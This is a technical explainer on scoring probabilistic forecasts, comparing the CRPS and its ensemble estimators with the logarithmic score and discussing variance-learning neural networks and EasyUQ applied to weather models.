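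The expected scores come from a formula by Leung and colleagues. For an unbiased normal forecast whose standard deviation is $r$ times the true $\sigma_Q$, the expected CRPS is

$$\frac{\sigma_Q}{\sqrt{\pi}}\left[\sqrt{2(1 + r^2)} - r\right].$$

The wide forecast scores worse than the point forecast of 0. According to the formula, a distribution centred on the true mean scores better than a point forecast at that mean only if its standard deviation is less than $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.8, times the true one. Overstating the spread threefold adds 0.267 to the expected score, three times the 0.089 added by understating it threefold.

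The CRPS averages over all buyers, so a forecast with a better CRPS can still be worse for a particular buyer. The shop that lost \$9 on each unit short and \$1 on each unit left over had slightly lower costs with the wide forecast than with the mean alone, even though the mean alone has the better CRPS.

Unlike RMSE, the CRPS also rewards a forecaster for knowing which days are risky. The ferry company's wind forecasts had errors with a standard deviation of 1 knot on calm days and 5 knots on stormy ones, and an overall RMSE of 3.61 knots. A forecaster who states the right spread each day has an expected CRPS of 1.69 knots. A forecaster who makes the same point forecasts but states a spread of 3.61 knots every day has an expected CRPS of 1.92 knots, about 13% higher.

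### Estimating the score from an ensemble

Many forecasts exist only as an ensemble of $M$ members, $x_1, \dots, x_M$. The standard estimator treats the members as the whole distribution, with probability $1/M$ on each:

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} |x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|.$$

The double sum includes each member's distance from itself, which is always zero, so a small ensemble gets too little credit for spread. If the members are independent draws from a distribution, the expected score is too high by $\mathbb{E}|X - X'|/(2M)$. For the accurate forecaster, the expected score is 0.846 with two members, 0.621 with ten and 0.575 with fifty, compared with 0.564 for the full distribution.

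The bias matters because it is larger for forecasters with more spread. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* shows the effect with the Brier score and an ensemble of one member. Suppose an event has a 25% chance. A member drawn with the true probability predicts the event a quarter of the time and has an expected score of 3/8. A member that never predicts the event has a better expected score of 1/4. The incentive to underpredict weakens with more members but remains. An ensemble of four scores best if each member predicts the event with probability 17%, and an ensemble of eight with 21%.

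The same happens with the CRPS. When the outcome follows N(0,1), a normal ensemble gets its lowest expected standard CRPS with a standard deviation of 0.38 for two members, 0.83 for ten and 0.96 for fifty.

The fair CRPS removes this bias by averaging only over pairs of different members:

$$\text{fair CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} |x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|.$$

The expected value of the fair CRPS equals the CRPS of the underlying distribution for any ensemble of two or more independent members. Ferro calls a score fair if its expected value is best when the members come from the same distribution as the outcome.

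The choice of estimator depends on what someone wants to judge. The standard version gives zero probability to outcomes outside the members' range, although 18% of outcomes fall there even with a perfect ten-member ensemble. But a user who receives only ten members has to act on those ten, so scoringrules uses the standard version by default. The fair version suits comparisons between forecasting systems with ensembles of different sizes.

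### Two members

With two members, the fair CRPS becomes

$$\tfrac12\bigl(|x_1 - y| + |x_2 - y| - |x_1 - x_2|\bigr).$$

*DLESyM-Ocean* (Espinosa, Cresswell-Clay and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an ocean model, works out the score for an ensemble of two members. If the outcome lies between the members, the score is zero, because their distances to the outcome add up to the distance between them. If it lies outside, the score is the distance to the nearer member. Members at 8 and 12 score 0 for an outcome of 10 and 1 for an outcome of 13. Members at 0 and 1,000 also score 0 for an outcome of 10.

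This does not favour very wide ensembles, because two independent draws from a wide distribution often land on the same side of the outcome, and both can then be far from it. The table shows what happens when the outcome follows N(0,1).

| Two-member ensembles | Narrow | Accurate | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the outcome lies between the members | 14% | 33% | 47% |
| Average distance to the nearer member otherwise | 0.76 | 0.85 | 1.56 |
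| Expected fair CRPS | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Expected standard CRPS | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.68 |

The fair version ranks the accurate forecaster first, while the standard version prefers the narrow one.

For larger ensembles, the fair CRPS is the average of this two-member score over all pairs. So if the highest member is above the outcome, it can move up any distance without changing the score. In every pair that includes it, either the outcome lies between the two members or the other member is nearer the outcome. Likewise, if the lowest member is below the outcome, it can move down any distance.

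The fair CRPS is still proper on average, because a forecaster cannot know in advance which member will be the highest or where the outcome will fall. The weakness matters when the score is used to train a model, because an outlying member gets no correction for that case. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, describe the extreme case, where every member but one equals the outcome and the last can take any value without changing the score. They warn that the low-precision arithmetic common in machine learning makes such ties more likely.

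Their remedy, the almost fair CRPS, is a weighted average of the two estimators:

$$\text{almost fair CRPS} = \alpha \times \text{fair CRPS} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{standard CRPS}.$$

Lang and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.95$. With two members, this adds 0.0125 times the distance between them to the fair score. For an outcome of 10, members at 8 and 12 now score 0.05, while members at 0 and 1,000 score 12.5, so minimising the score pulls the runaway member back.

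This brings back a little of the old bias. For normal distributions and $\alpha = 0.95$, the expected score is lowest when the spread is about 95% of the true spread with two members and 98% with four.

Fairness also depends on the members being independent draws, given the starting conditions. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, studies corrections that adjust each member using the mean of the whole ensemble. Suppose such a correction can stretch a two-member ensemble, moving both members away from their mean symmetrically. The more it stretches them, the more often the interval between them contains the outcome, so the expected fair score keeps falling towards zero and no finite stretch is best.

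For larger ensembles, the spread that gives the best fair score is finite but still too wide. When the predictable part of the outcome varies much more than the noise, Roberts's formula implies that a ten-member ensemble with the correct spread would get its best fair score if that spread were increased by 24%. Roberts found similar over-dispersion with a neural network that let members exchange information. A version that corrected each member separately stayed reliable whether trained on three members or nine.

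### Weak sensitivity to extremes

Critics often object that the CRPS barely penalises a forecaster who dismisses rare events. The narrow forecaster put the chance of an outcome above 2 at one in a billion, when the true chance was 2.3%. If the outcome is 3, the narrow forecaster's CRPS is only 0.37 higher than the accurate forecaster's. For a distant outcome, the CRPS of a normal forecast is about $|y - \mu| - 0.56\sigma$, so the difference stays below 0.38 however extreme the outcome.

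*Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) shows a similar pattern for a skewed forecast of a positive quantity, a gamma distribution with a mean of 3. As the outcome approaches zero, where the forecast puts very little probability, the logarithmic score rises steeply, while the CRPS rises slowly and reaches only 1.9 at zero.

In the expected CRPS, a wrong probability at a threshold adds a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast CDF and the true CDF, so stating 0% when the truth is 2.3% adds as much as stating 50% when the truth is 52.3%. Thresholds above 2 account for only about 0.1% of the narrow forecaster's extra expected penalty.

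One reply is to give extreme thresholds more weight. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies each squared gap by a weight chosen in advance:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,w(z)\,dz.$$

The usual weight is 1 above a threshold $t$ and 0 below it. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds* (2024) explains that the resulting score equals the ordinary CRPS after moving all the forecast probability below $t$ to $t$. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* adds that an outcome below $t$ must also be moved to $t$.

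Suppose the threshold is 30 °C, three ensemble members predict 28, 31 and 33, and the temperature reaches 27. Raising values below the threshold to 30 gives members of 30, 31 and 33 and an outcome of 30. The members' average distance from the outcome is 1.33 and the spread term, which is subtracted, is 0.67, so the standard estimator gives a score of 0.67 °C for this false alarm. If all the members had been below 30, the score would have been zero.

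Weighting removes the influence of ordinary outcomes, but it does not make the score much more sensitive to small probabilities. With $t = 2$, the expected scores are 0.0085 for the narrow forecaster, 0.0084 for the accurate one and 0.069 for the wide one. The weighted score clearly penalises a forecaster who exaggerates the probability of extremes, but it gives almost the same result for one who considers them impossible as for one who gives the right probability.

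If the weight is zero below $t$, two forecasts with the same upper tail also always get the same score, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. A small positive weight below $t$ avoids this.

### Averages dominated by variable places

The second criticism is that when cases differ in uncertainty, the most variable ones have the most influence on the average CRPS. This is because doubling every number in a forecast and its outcome doubles the CRPS. Even with perfect forecasts, the stormy half of the ferry company's days would contribute five sixths of its total CRPS. The same scaling has the advantage that changing the units from miles to kilometres never changes a ranking.

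Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, illustrate the problem with two normal outcomes whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. Suppose one forecaster states standard deviations of 0.3 and 1, and another states 0.1 and 1.5. The first forecaster's error adds 0.027 to the expected CRPS and the second's adds 0.028, so their scores are nearly equal, although the first overstated a standard deviation by a factor of 3 and the second by a factor of only 1.5.

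Bolin and Wallin note that when researchers test a map built from scattered measurements by leaving out one station at a time, isolated stations count most in the average CRPS because they are the hardest to predict.

Their alternative, the scaled CRPS, divides the distance from the outcome by the forecast's own spread and adds a penalty for spread:

$$\text{scaled CRPS}(F, y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}|X - y|}{\mathbb{E}|X - X'|} + \tfrac12 \log \mathbb{E}|X - X'|.$$

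The scaled continuous ranked probability score is proper and can be computed from an ensemble and the observation. A small relative error has the same expected penalty at any scale. In the example, the threefold error adds 0.29 to the expected penalty and the 1.5-fold error adds 0.05, so the second forecaster does clearly better.

The scaled CRPS also ranks the wide forecaster of N(0,1) ahead of the narrow one, whereas the CRPS ranks the narrow one ahead. The order reverses because dividing by a small spread magnifies the narrow forecaster's errors.

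Larger cases should sometimes count more. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, where weighting each county equally would give a person in a small county more weight than one in a large county. A retailer that loses more money on errors in its best-selling products may also want a score that grows with the scale.

Meteorologists more often use a skill score, which measures improvement relative to a reference such as the long-run distribution for the time of year. ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* describes a headline measure of this kind, the number of days ahead at which the skill score for temperature about 1.5 km up falls below 25%. By that measure, forecasts for nine to ten days ahead are now as good as forecasts for four to five days ahead were in the late 1990s.

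Dividing the forecast's overall average score by the reference's still gives the most variable places too much weight, because they dominate both averages. Computing a skill score for each place and then averaging weights the places more equally. However, skill scores give forecasters an incentive to hedge, and this approach strengthens it because each score rests on fewer cases. With a threshold-weighted CRPS, the skill score can also be unstable because it divides by a reference average that is very close to zero. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) found such an average for extreme heat, because temperatures so rarely passed the threshold.

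The score is proper if the divisor is fixed in advance, for example as the reference's average CRPS at each place over earlier years. Neither the forecaster's report nor the new outcomes can then change the divisor, so each place's score is the CRPS multiplied by a constant.

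## The logarithmic score and where it disagrees with the CRPS

The logarithmic score, or log score, is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. For a continuous quantity, the density $f(y)$ at the outcome takes the place of the probability:

$$\text{LogS}(F, y) = -\log f(y).$$

With natural logarithms, the baker's predictive distribution scores as follows.

| Cakes demanded | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 24 |
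|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Log score | 1.61 | 0.92 | 1.61 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

A forecaster who gave the outcome 100% scores 0, and one who gave it 0% scores infinity. For continuous quantities the score can be negative, because densities can be above 1. The score also depends on the units. Measuring a quantity in dozens instead of single units multiplies every density by 12 and lowers every forecaster's score by $\log 12$, about 2.5, so the difference between two forecasters' scores stays the same.

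### The Kullback–Leibler divergence

If the true probabilities are $g(y)$ and the forecaster reports $f(y)$, the extra expected penalty is

$$\sum_y g(y) \log \frac{g(y)}{f(y)},$$

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To see that it is never negative, use the fact that $\log u \le u - 1$ for every positive $u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Setting $u = f/g$ gives

$$\sum_y g \log \frac{g}{f} = -\sum_y g \log \frac{f}{g} \;\ge\; -\sum_y g\left(\frac{f}{g} - 1\right) = 1 - \sum_y f \;\ge\; 0.$$

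Both sides are zero only if $f = g$ at every outcome, so the log score is strictly proper. For densities, integrals replace the sums.

The baker's distribution has an expected log score of 1.47. A forecaster who gives each of the five values a 20% probability scores 1.61 every day, so the divergence is about 0.14.

Minimising the total log score is the same as maximising the likelihood, the standard way of fitting statistical models. In the baker's week, customers asked for 8, 6, 10, 8 and 24 cakes. If the days are independent, the forecast gave this week a probability of $0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.00064$. Minus the logarithm of that product is 7.35, the sum of the five daily log scores. The model with the lowest total log score therefore gave the data the highest probability.

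### Only the outcome counts

Suppose customers ask for 8 cakes. One forecaster gave a 40% probability to 8 cakes and 60% to 10, while another gave 40% to 8 and 60% to 24. Both have a log score of 0.92, because both gave the outcome a 40% probability. The first forecast has a CRPS of 0.72 cakes, and the second has a CRPS of 5.76 cakes.

Statisticians call the log score local because it ignores how the forecaster distributed probability among the outcomes that did not occur. Apart from rescaling, it is the only smooth proper rule with this property when there are more than two possible outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel prove this using entropy, and the proof for a finite number of outcomes needs only a little calculus.

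Let the penalty be $s(p)$, where $p$ is the probability stated for what happened. If the forecaster moves a small probability $h$ from outcome 2 to outcome 1, the expected penalty changes by $h\,[g_1 s'(p_1) - g_2 s'(p_2)]$. An honest report can be best only if this change is zero at $p = g$, so $g_1 s'(g_1) = g_2 s'(g_2)$. With three or more outcomes, $g_1$ and $g_2$ can be any two positive probabilities that add to less than 1, so the product $p\,s'(p)$ must be the same constant for every $p$. Only a logarithm satisfies that. With two outcomes, $g_2 = 1 - g_1$, and the Brier score also satisfies the condition.

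### Bets and codes

Suppose a bookmaker thinks all five values of demand are equally likely and pays \$5 for each \$1 staked on the right one. The baker bets everything every day, in proportion to the forecast: 20% of the money on 6 cakes, 40% on 8, and so on. If customers ask for 8, the 40% stake returns five times its value, which doubles the baker's money. If they ask for 6 or 10, the money stays the same, and if they ask for 12 or 24, it halves. It doubles on 40% of days and halves on 20%, so in the long run the net growth is about one doubling every five days.

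In general, each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by $f(y)/q(y)$, where $q$ is the bookmaker's distribution. The logarithm of wealth therefore grows by the bookmaker's log score minus the gambler's. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) traces this strategy to Kelly, who showed that betting in proportion to the true probabilities makes wealth grow fastest. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that a gambler who bets on a forecast of 0% or 100% loses everything when it is wrong, which corresponds to an infinite log score.

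The log score also measures the length of a message. An efficient code uses short codewords for common outcomes, ideally $-\log_2 p$ bits for an outcome of probability $p$. A baker who reports demand to a supplier every day needs 2.12 bits on average with a code built for the true distribution, and 2.32 with one built for five equally likely values. According to *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024), the base-2 version is also called the ignorance score.

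### Squared error as a log score

A normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has the log score

$$\tfrac12 \log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If $\sigma$ is the same fixed number in every case, the first term is a constant and the second is the squared error times a constant. Training with squared error therefore amounts to fitting normal forecasts that all have the same spread. (Absolute error corresponds in the same way to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal.)

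To turn the fitted means into distributions, a forecaster can estimate a common spread afterwards. The spread with the best log score is the RMSE, which was 3.61 knots for the ferry company's wind forecasts. Using that spread every day gives an expected log score of 2.70, while using the right spread each day (1 knot when calm, 5 when stormy) gives 2.22. Squared-error training cannot learn these daily spreads because its loss doesn't depend on the spread.

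### Letting the spread vary

The remedy is to have the model output a variance $v(x)$ as well as a mean $\mu(x)$ for each input $x$, and to train both with the normal log score. Without its constant, the loss is

$$\tfrac12 \log v(x) + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\,v(x)}.$$

The first term penalises a large variance, and the second penalises a variance that is too small for the miss. For inputs with conditional mean $m$ and conditional variance $V$, the expected loss is

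$$\tfrac12 \log v + \frac{V + (m - \mu)^2}{2v}.$$

The best $\mu$ is $m$ for any $v$, and the best $v$ is then $V$. This holds even if the outcomes aren't normal, but the model learns only their mean and variance. For the cakes it would learn a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 5, which gives a 2% chance of negative demand and has no separate peak for the bulk order.

If the predicted mean is wrong, the best variance is $V + (m - \mu)^2$, so the model can reduce the loss by treating its own error as noise. This can slow training, because each outcome pulls the predicted mean towards it with a strength of $(y - \mu)/v$, compared with $y - \mu$ under squared error. Suppose a network misses some points by 0.4 and others by 0.01, and its predicted standard deviations match these misses. Under squared error, the badly fitted points pull 40 times harder than the others. Under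 the log score, the pulls are $0.4/0.16 = 2.5$ and $0.01/0.0001 = 100$, so the badly fitted points pull one-fortieth as hard.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed this on a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained with squared error found the best fit after 100,000 updates, while one trained with the learned-variance loss still fitted part of the wave badly after 10 million. The second network first predicted a straight line with a wide spread around it, then began to follow the wave from one end. As the spread shrank there, those points dominated the updates. In effect, training sampled points from the badly fitted region about a hundredth as often as it would have under equal weighting.

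Their fix multiplies each case's loss by $v^\beta$ and treats this weight as a constant during the update, so the network cannot lower the loss by changing the weight. The pull on the mean becomes $(y - \mu)/v^{1-\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the ordinary log score, while $\beta = 1$ gives the same pull on the mean as squared error, though the model still learns a variance. Seitzer and colleagues found that 0.5 generally gave the best compromise. *CAAL* (2026) lists other remedies, including heavier-tailed distributions and blocking the variance's effect on the rest of the network.

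*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) disputes how common the problem is, because its experiments generally did not produce it. Many existing methods worked well if they trained long enough for the mean to settle and the researchers then readjusted the variances on held-out data. Without held-out data, the variances were far too small. A large network can fit every training point, noise included, so its training errors approach zero and the loss keeps falling as the predicted variance shrinks.

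Jordahn and colleagues therefore train the mean first, freeze it, and fit a simple variance model on held-back data, using the network's intermediate layers as inputs. For one molecular energy in a standard chemistry dataset, this gave a log score of −3.46, compared with −2.93 for plain joint training and −2.85 for a single constant spread. Another 2026 paper, *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, still attributes poor fits partly to the weakened pull on the mean when some outcome values are rare in the data.

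### Too wide or too narrow

The three forecasters of N(0,1) all state the correct mean of 0, but they state standard deviations of 1/3, 1 and 3. The table gives their log scores for particular outcomes, then their expected log scores.

| | Narrow | Accurate | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, outcome 0 | −0.18 | 0.92 | 2.02 |
| Log score, outcome 1 | 4.32 | 1.42 | 2.07 |
| Log score, outcome 2 | 17.82 | 2.92 | 2.24 |
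| Log score, outcome 3 | 40.32 | 5.42 | 2.52 |
| Expected log score | 4.32 | 1.42 | 2.07 |
| Expected CRPS | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

Both scores rank the accurate forecaster first, as strictly proper rules must, but the wide forecaster beats the narrow one on the log score and loses to it on the CRPS.

For a normal forecast whose standard deviation is $r$ times the true one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

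$$\log r + \frac{1}{2r^2} - \frac12.$$

The logarithm grows slowly when $r$ is large, but $1/(2r^2)$ grows very quickly as $r$ shrinks, because outcomes then fall where the forecast has almost no density. Understating the spread threefold adds 2.90 to the expected score, and overstating it threefold adds 0.65.

Under the CRPS, overstating the spread by a factor of $r$ adds exactly $r$ times as much to the expected score as understating it by the same factor. The divergence of the CRPS is the squared gap between the forecast and true CDFs, summed over thresholds, so swapping the forecast and the truth doesn't change it. Forecasting a spread of 3 when the truth is 1 therefore adds as much as forecasting 1 when the truth is 3. The CRPS is proportional to the units of the outcome, so this is three times what forecasting 1/3 adds when the truth is 1.

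The asymmetry matters less for small errors. If the stated spread is the true one multiplied or divided by 1.1, the CRPS penalty is a tenth larger for the overstated spread, while the log score penalty is about a seventh larger for the understated one.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that the CRPS favours the narrower forecast in this comparison for any distribution with a finite mean. The log score follows no such general rule. It favours overstating the scale of normal, exponential, Laplace and gamma distributions. It penalises the two errors equally for the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, and it favours understating the scale of the inverse gamma. The inverse gamma has almost no density near zero, and overstating its scale extends this low-density region to values that do occur.

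With counts, the usual pattern can also reverse, so that the log score penalises a forecast that is too wide more than one that is too narrow. Suppose a shop sells an average of 4 units a day and sales follow a Poisson distribution, in which the mean also determines the spread. Compared with forecasting the true mean, forecasting a mean of 8 adds 1.23 to the expected log score, while the narrower forecast with a mean of 2 adds 0.77.

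For yes-or-no events, *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) showed that the log score penalises overconfidence more than caution. If the chance of rain is 70%, forecasts of 50% and 90% have the same expected Brier score. But under the log score, the expected penalty is 0.15 higher for the 90% forecast than for a 70% forecast, and 0.08 higher for the 50% forecast.

### Covid deaths, heat and retail sales

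Buchweitz and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real forecasts, where nobody knows the true distribution. The Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected predictions of weekly deaths in each American state, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to March 2023. The researchers ranked ten leading forecasters by each score. On average, the four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on the log score than on the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places higher on the CRPS than on the log score. One team was sixth on the log score and second on the CRPS, but the hub's combined forecast was first on both.

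They also shifted and stretched the death forecasts to see how the average scores changed. The log score gave better scores to forecasts that were too low than to those too high by the same amount, while the CRPS scored both alike. The death forecasts were skewed to the right, so their density fell gently on the right and steeply on the left, where more outcomes land if the forecast is too high.

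For temperature, they compared 30 climate models with the monthly summer maxima observed at 3,055 places from 1950 to 2014. At each place they first shifted the model's distribution to the observed mean, so that only the spread could be wrong. Where a model's spread was too large by some factor, they made it too small by the same factor, and the CRPS divergence improved for all 30 models. Where the spread was too small, they made it too large by the same factor, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence improved for all 30.

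The third dataset came from the M5 competition, in which teams forecast nine quantiles of retail sales. Among the 50 best entries, those with wider forecasts again ranked higher on the log score and those with narrower forecasts ranked higher on the CRPS.

The Covid and retail forecasts consisted of quantiles, which have no density. Buchweitz and colleagues had to fill in the gaps between quantiles and attach exponential tails, so the log scores in those two comparisons partly reflect their choice of tail. The temperature comparison also relied on smoothed densities, but its result is harder to attribute to the smoothing because every model moved in the same direction.

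### Hedging when conditions change

Buchweitz and colleagues also ask what happens under a proper rule if a forecaster knows the past distribution perfectly but suspects that conditions will change.

Suppose a waiting time has followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 hour. From now on the mean will be either 2 hours or half an hour. The forecaster knows only that doubling and halving are equally likely, and will report an exponential distribution. The theory shows whether the reported mean should be above or below 1 hour, and the best values can be calculated.

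| Scoring rule | Best mean to report |
|---|---|
| Log score | 1.25 hours |
| CRPS | 1.14 hours |
| Quadratic score | 0.88 hours |

The quadratic score is the integral of the squared density minus twice the density at the outcome. Forecasters gain under the first two rules by reporting longer and more variable waits than they have seen, and under the third by reporting shorter and less variable ones.

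This does not contradict propriety. Someone who knew the odds of each change would report the mixture of the two possible distributions, and no other report would have a lower expected score under any of the three rules. The temptation to hedge arises because the forecaster cannot specify the mixture and stays with a single exponential. It is also weak here, since hedging lowers the expected CRPS only from 0.750 to 0.746. But an organiser who wants forecasters to report what past data imply cannot rely on a proper score alone.

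### Choosing between them

The log score and the CRPS suit different users. The CRPS is an average cost over many buyers who stock a product, while the log score determines how fast a gambler's wealth will grow if they reinvest everything. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) defends the log score by arguing that a bookmaker who chooses forecasts by a non-local score can expect to lose money to a gambler with a better log score. If the narrow forecaster, who issues N(0,1), set the odds, the wide forecaster's wealth would typically grow about ninefold with each bet, even though the narrow forecaster has the better CRPS.

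The log score is much more sensitive than the CRPS to errors in the probabilities of rare events. If the outcome is 3, the narrow forecaster, who thought it practically impossible, scores 34.9 worse than the accurate one on the log score and 0.37 worse on the CRPS. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains that for yes-or-no events the log score is most sensitive to errors near 0% and 100%, while the Brier score is equally sensitive at all probabilities. Saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% adds nearly 90 times as much to the expected log score as saying 49.1% when the truth is 50%. The CRPS, which is built from Brier scores, penalises the two errors equally.

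Because of this sensitivity, a single outcome can make the average infinite. Buchweitz and colleagues cite both sides of a long argument about this. Riccardo Benedetti defended the infinite penalty because it makes forecasters consider every possible event, however unlikely. Reinhard Selten objected that it is hard, and perhaps arbitrary, to choose tiny probabilities merely to avoid an infinite loss. *Distributional Fitting and Tail Analysis of Lead-Time Compositions* (2026), a study of how far ahead people book on Airbnb, added $10^{-16}$ to its probabilities to avoid dividing by zero. This caps the penalty for a surprise at 36.8, whereas adding $10^{-6}$ would cap it at 13.8, so the worst penalties depend on a number unrelated to bookings.

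Errors in the data cause similar trouble. Suppose someone types 10 instead of 1 on two days out of 100. The average log score of the accurate N(0,1) forecaster rises to about 2.41 and that of the wide forecaster to about 2.18, so the wide forecaster scores better. The accurate forecaster still has the better CRPS, 0.74 to 0.98. Economists give robustness to outliers as one reason for using the CRPS. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) adds that the CRPS gives more credit for probability close to the outcome, and reports both scores.

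Credit for near misses makes sense when the distance between outcomes matters, as with temperatures or numbers of cakes. It makes less sense when outcomes have no natural order. If the forecast is for which of five candidates will win an election, the CRPS depends on how the candidates are numbered. Supporters of locality also object in principle to judging forecasters on the probabilities they gave to things that did not happen. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2019) calls the choice between locality and sensitivity to distance "ultimately subjective".

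The log score has an advantage when cases differ greatly in uncertainty, because its divergence does not depend on scale. In Bolin and Wallin's example, the CRPS gives almost the same penalty to a threefold error in a small spread as to a 1.5-fold error in a large one, while the log score adds 0.65 for the first and 0.13 for the second.

The log score also needs a density, which many forecasts don't have. A 50-member ensemble is a list of 50 numbers, and computing its log score requires smoothing them into a density. Krüger and colleagues studied forecasts that consist of thousands of simulated values and asked when the score of an approximation built from those values approaches the score of the underlying distribution. Using the values directly works for the CRPS under minimal conditions, but smoothing them for the log score works only under much stricter ones. If the model gives a formula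 for the forecast distribution at each simulated parameter setting, averaging those formulas gives a better approximation for either score.

A forecaster can exploit the log score when a quantity, such as rainfall, is exactly zero on many days. Putting 70% of the probability into a spike between 0 and 0.001 mm would give a density of 700 per mm on every dry day. Halving the width of the spike would double that density, so the log score could fall without limit while the forecast hardly changed. To prevent this, the evaluator has to score the probability of a dry day separately from the density of the amounts on wet days. The CRPS needs no such adjustment, because it uses only the CDF, which may jump at zero.

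## How models are made to produce distributions

Forecasters get predictive distributions from models in three main ways. They can take a model that issues single numbers and use its past errors to turn each number into a distribution. They can train a neural network on the CRPS to produce an ensemble. Or they can use diffusion, in which a network learns to remove noise from past outcomes and then turns pure noise into forecasts.

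### Converting a finished point forecast

A forecaster can use a model's past forecasts and their outcomes to turn its next forecast into a distribution, without knowing how the model works. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2023) does this with one main assumption, that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of exceeding any given level.

Suppose the baker has kept records of five days.

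| Forecast | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 7 | 6 | 11 | 9 | 15 |
| Was demand 10 or less? (1 = yes) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fitted probability of 10 or less | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The method takes one threshold at a time, here 10 cakes, and records each outcome as 1 if it is at or below the threshold and 0 if it is above. The probability of staying at or below 10 should never rise as the forecast rises, but the recorded values go from 0 at a forecast of 10 to 1 at a forecast of 12. The method replaces both values with their average, 0.5. Among all sequences that never rise, the result has the smallest total squared distance from the recorded values.

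Repeating this at every threshold gives a full CDF for each forecast. Forecasts of 6 and 8 both give 6 and 7 cakes a 50% chance each, and forecasts of 10 and 12 both give 9 and 11 cakes a 50% chance each. For a forecast of 9, which is not in the records, the method averages the CDFs for 8 and 10, which gives 6, 7, 9 and 11 cakes a 25% chance each.

Statisticians call this isotonic distributional regression, and EasyUQ applies it to a single model output. Among all distributions that respect the ordering, the ones it produces have the lowest average CRPS on the past data, because the CRPS adds up squared gaps over thresholds and the method minimises the average squared gap at each one. For the same reason, they are also the best under any weighting of the thresholds.

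The basic method turns the baker's forecast of 14 into a 100% chance of 15 cakes, because the records contain only one day like it. Walz and colleagues use much longer records, such as 5,114 temperature forecasts for a point in Poland. Even with long records, the basic method gives zero probability to values that have never occurred. A smoothed version spreads each past value into a small curve, which gives nearby values some probability and supplies the density that the log score needs.

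The ordering assumption is rarely exactly true. Suppose the ferry company forecasts 10 knots on a calm day, with a standard deviation of 1, and 20 knots on a stormy day, with a standard deviation of 5. The stormy day has the higher forecast but also the higher chance of a wind below 7 knots. That chance is under 1% on both days, and Walz and colleagues argue that such violations usually matter little. A more serious limit is that the method uses only the forecast itself. If the company forecasts 15 knots on both a calm day and a stormy day, the two days get the same distribution.

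EasyUQ depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it can also compare models that forecast different functionals. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, apply it directly to the test data and call the average CRPS of the resulting distributions the potential CRPS. They simulate 10,000 cases in which a hidden weather state, between 0 and 10, determines a skewed distribution for the outcome. Four imaginary models receive the state as input and output different summaries of that distribution.

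| Model reports | RMSE | MAE | Quantile loss at 90% | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

All four outputs rise and fall together, so they carry the same information and have the same potential CRPS. RMSE, however, favours the mean, MAE the median, and quantile loss the quantile at its chosen level. Likewise, shrinking a weather model's forecasts by a constant factor can lower their RMSE but can't improve their potential CRPS.

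Gneiting and colleagues then compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES on surface pressure, temperature and wind in 2020, up to ten days ahead. When all three models started from ECMWF's operational data, GraphCast had the best potential CRPS for every variable and lead time, so its advantage in RMSE did not come from smoothing alone. Brenowitz and colleagues had found the three models almost equal using lagged ensembles, but Gneiting and colleagues point out that those ensembles include members with shorter lead times, which makes their scores optimistic. The ranking for temperature is less certain, because when GraphCast started from ERA5 instead, its position relative to HRES depended on which data served as the truth.

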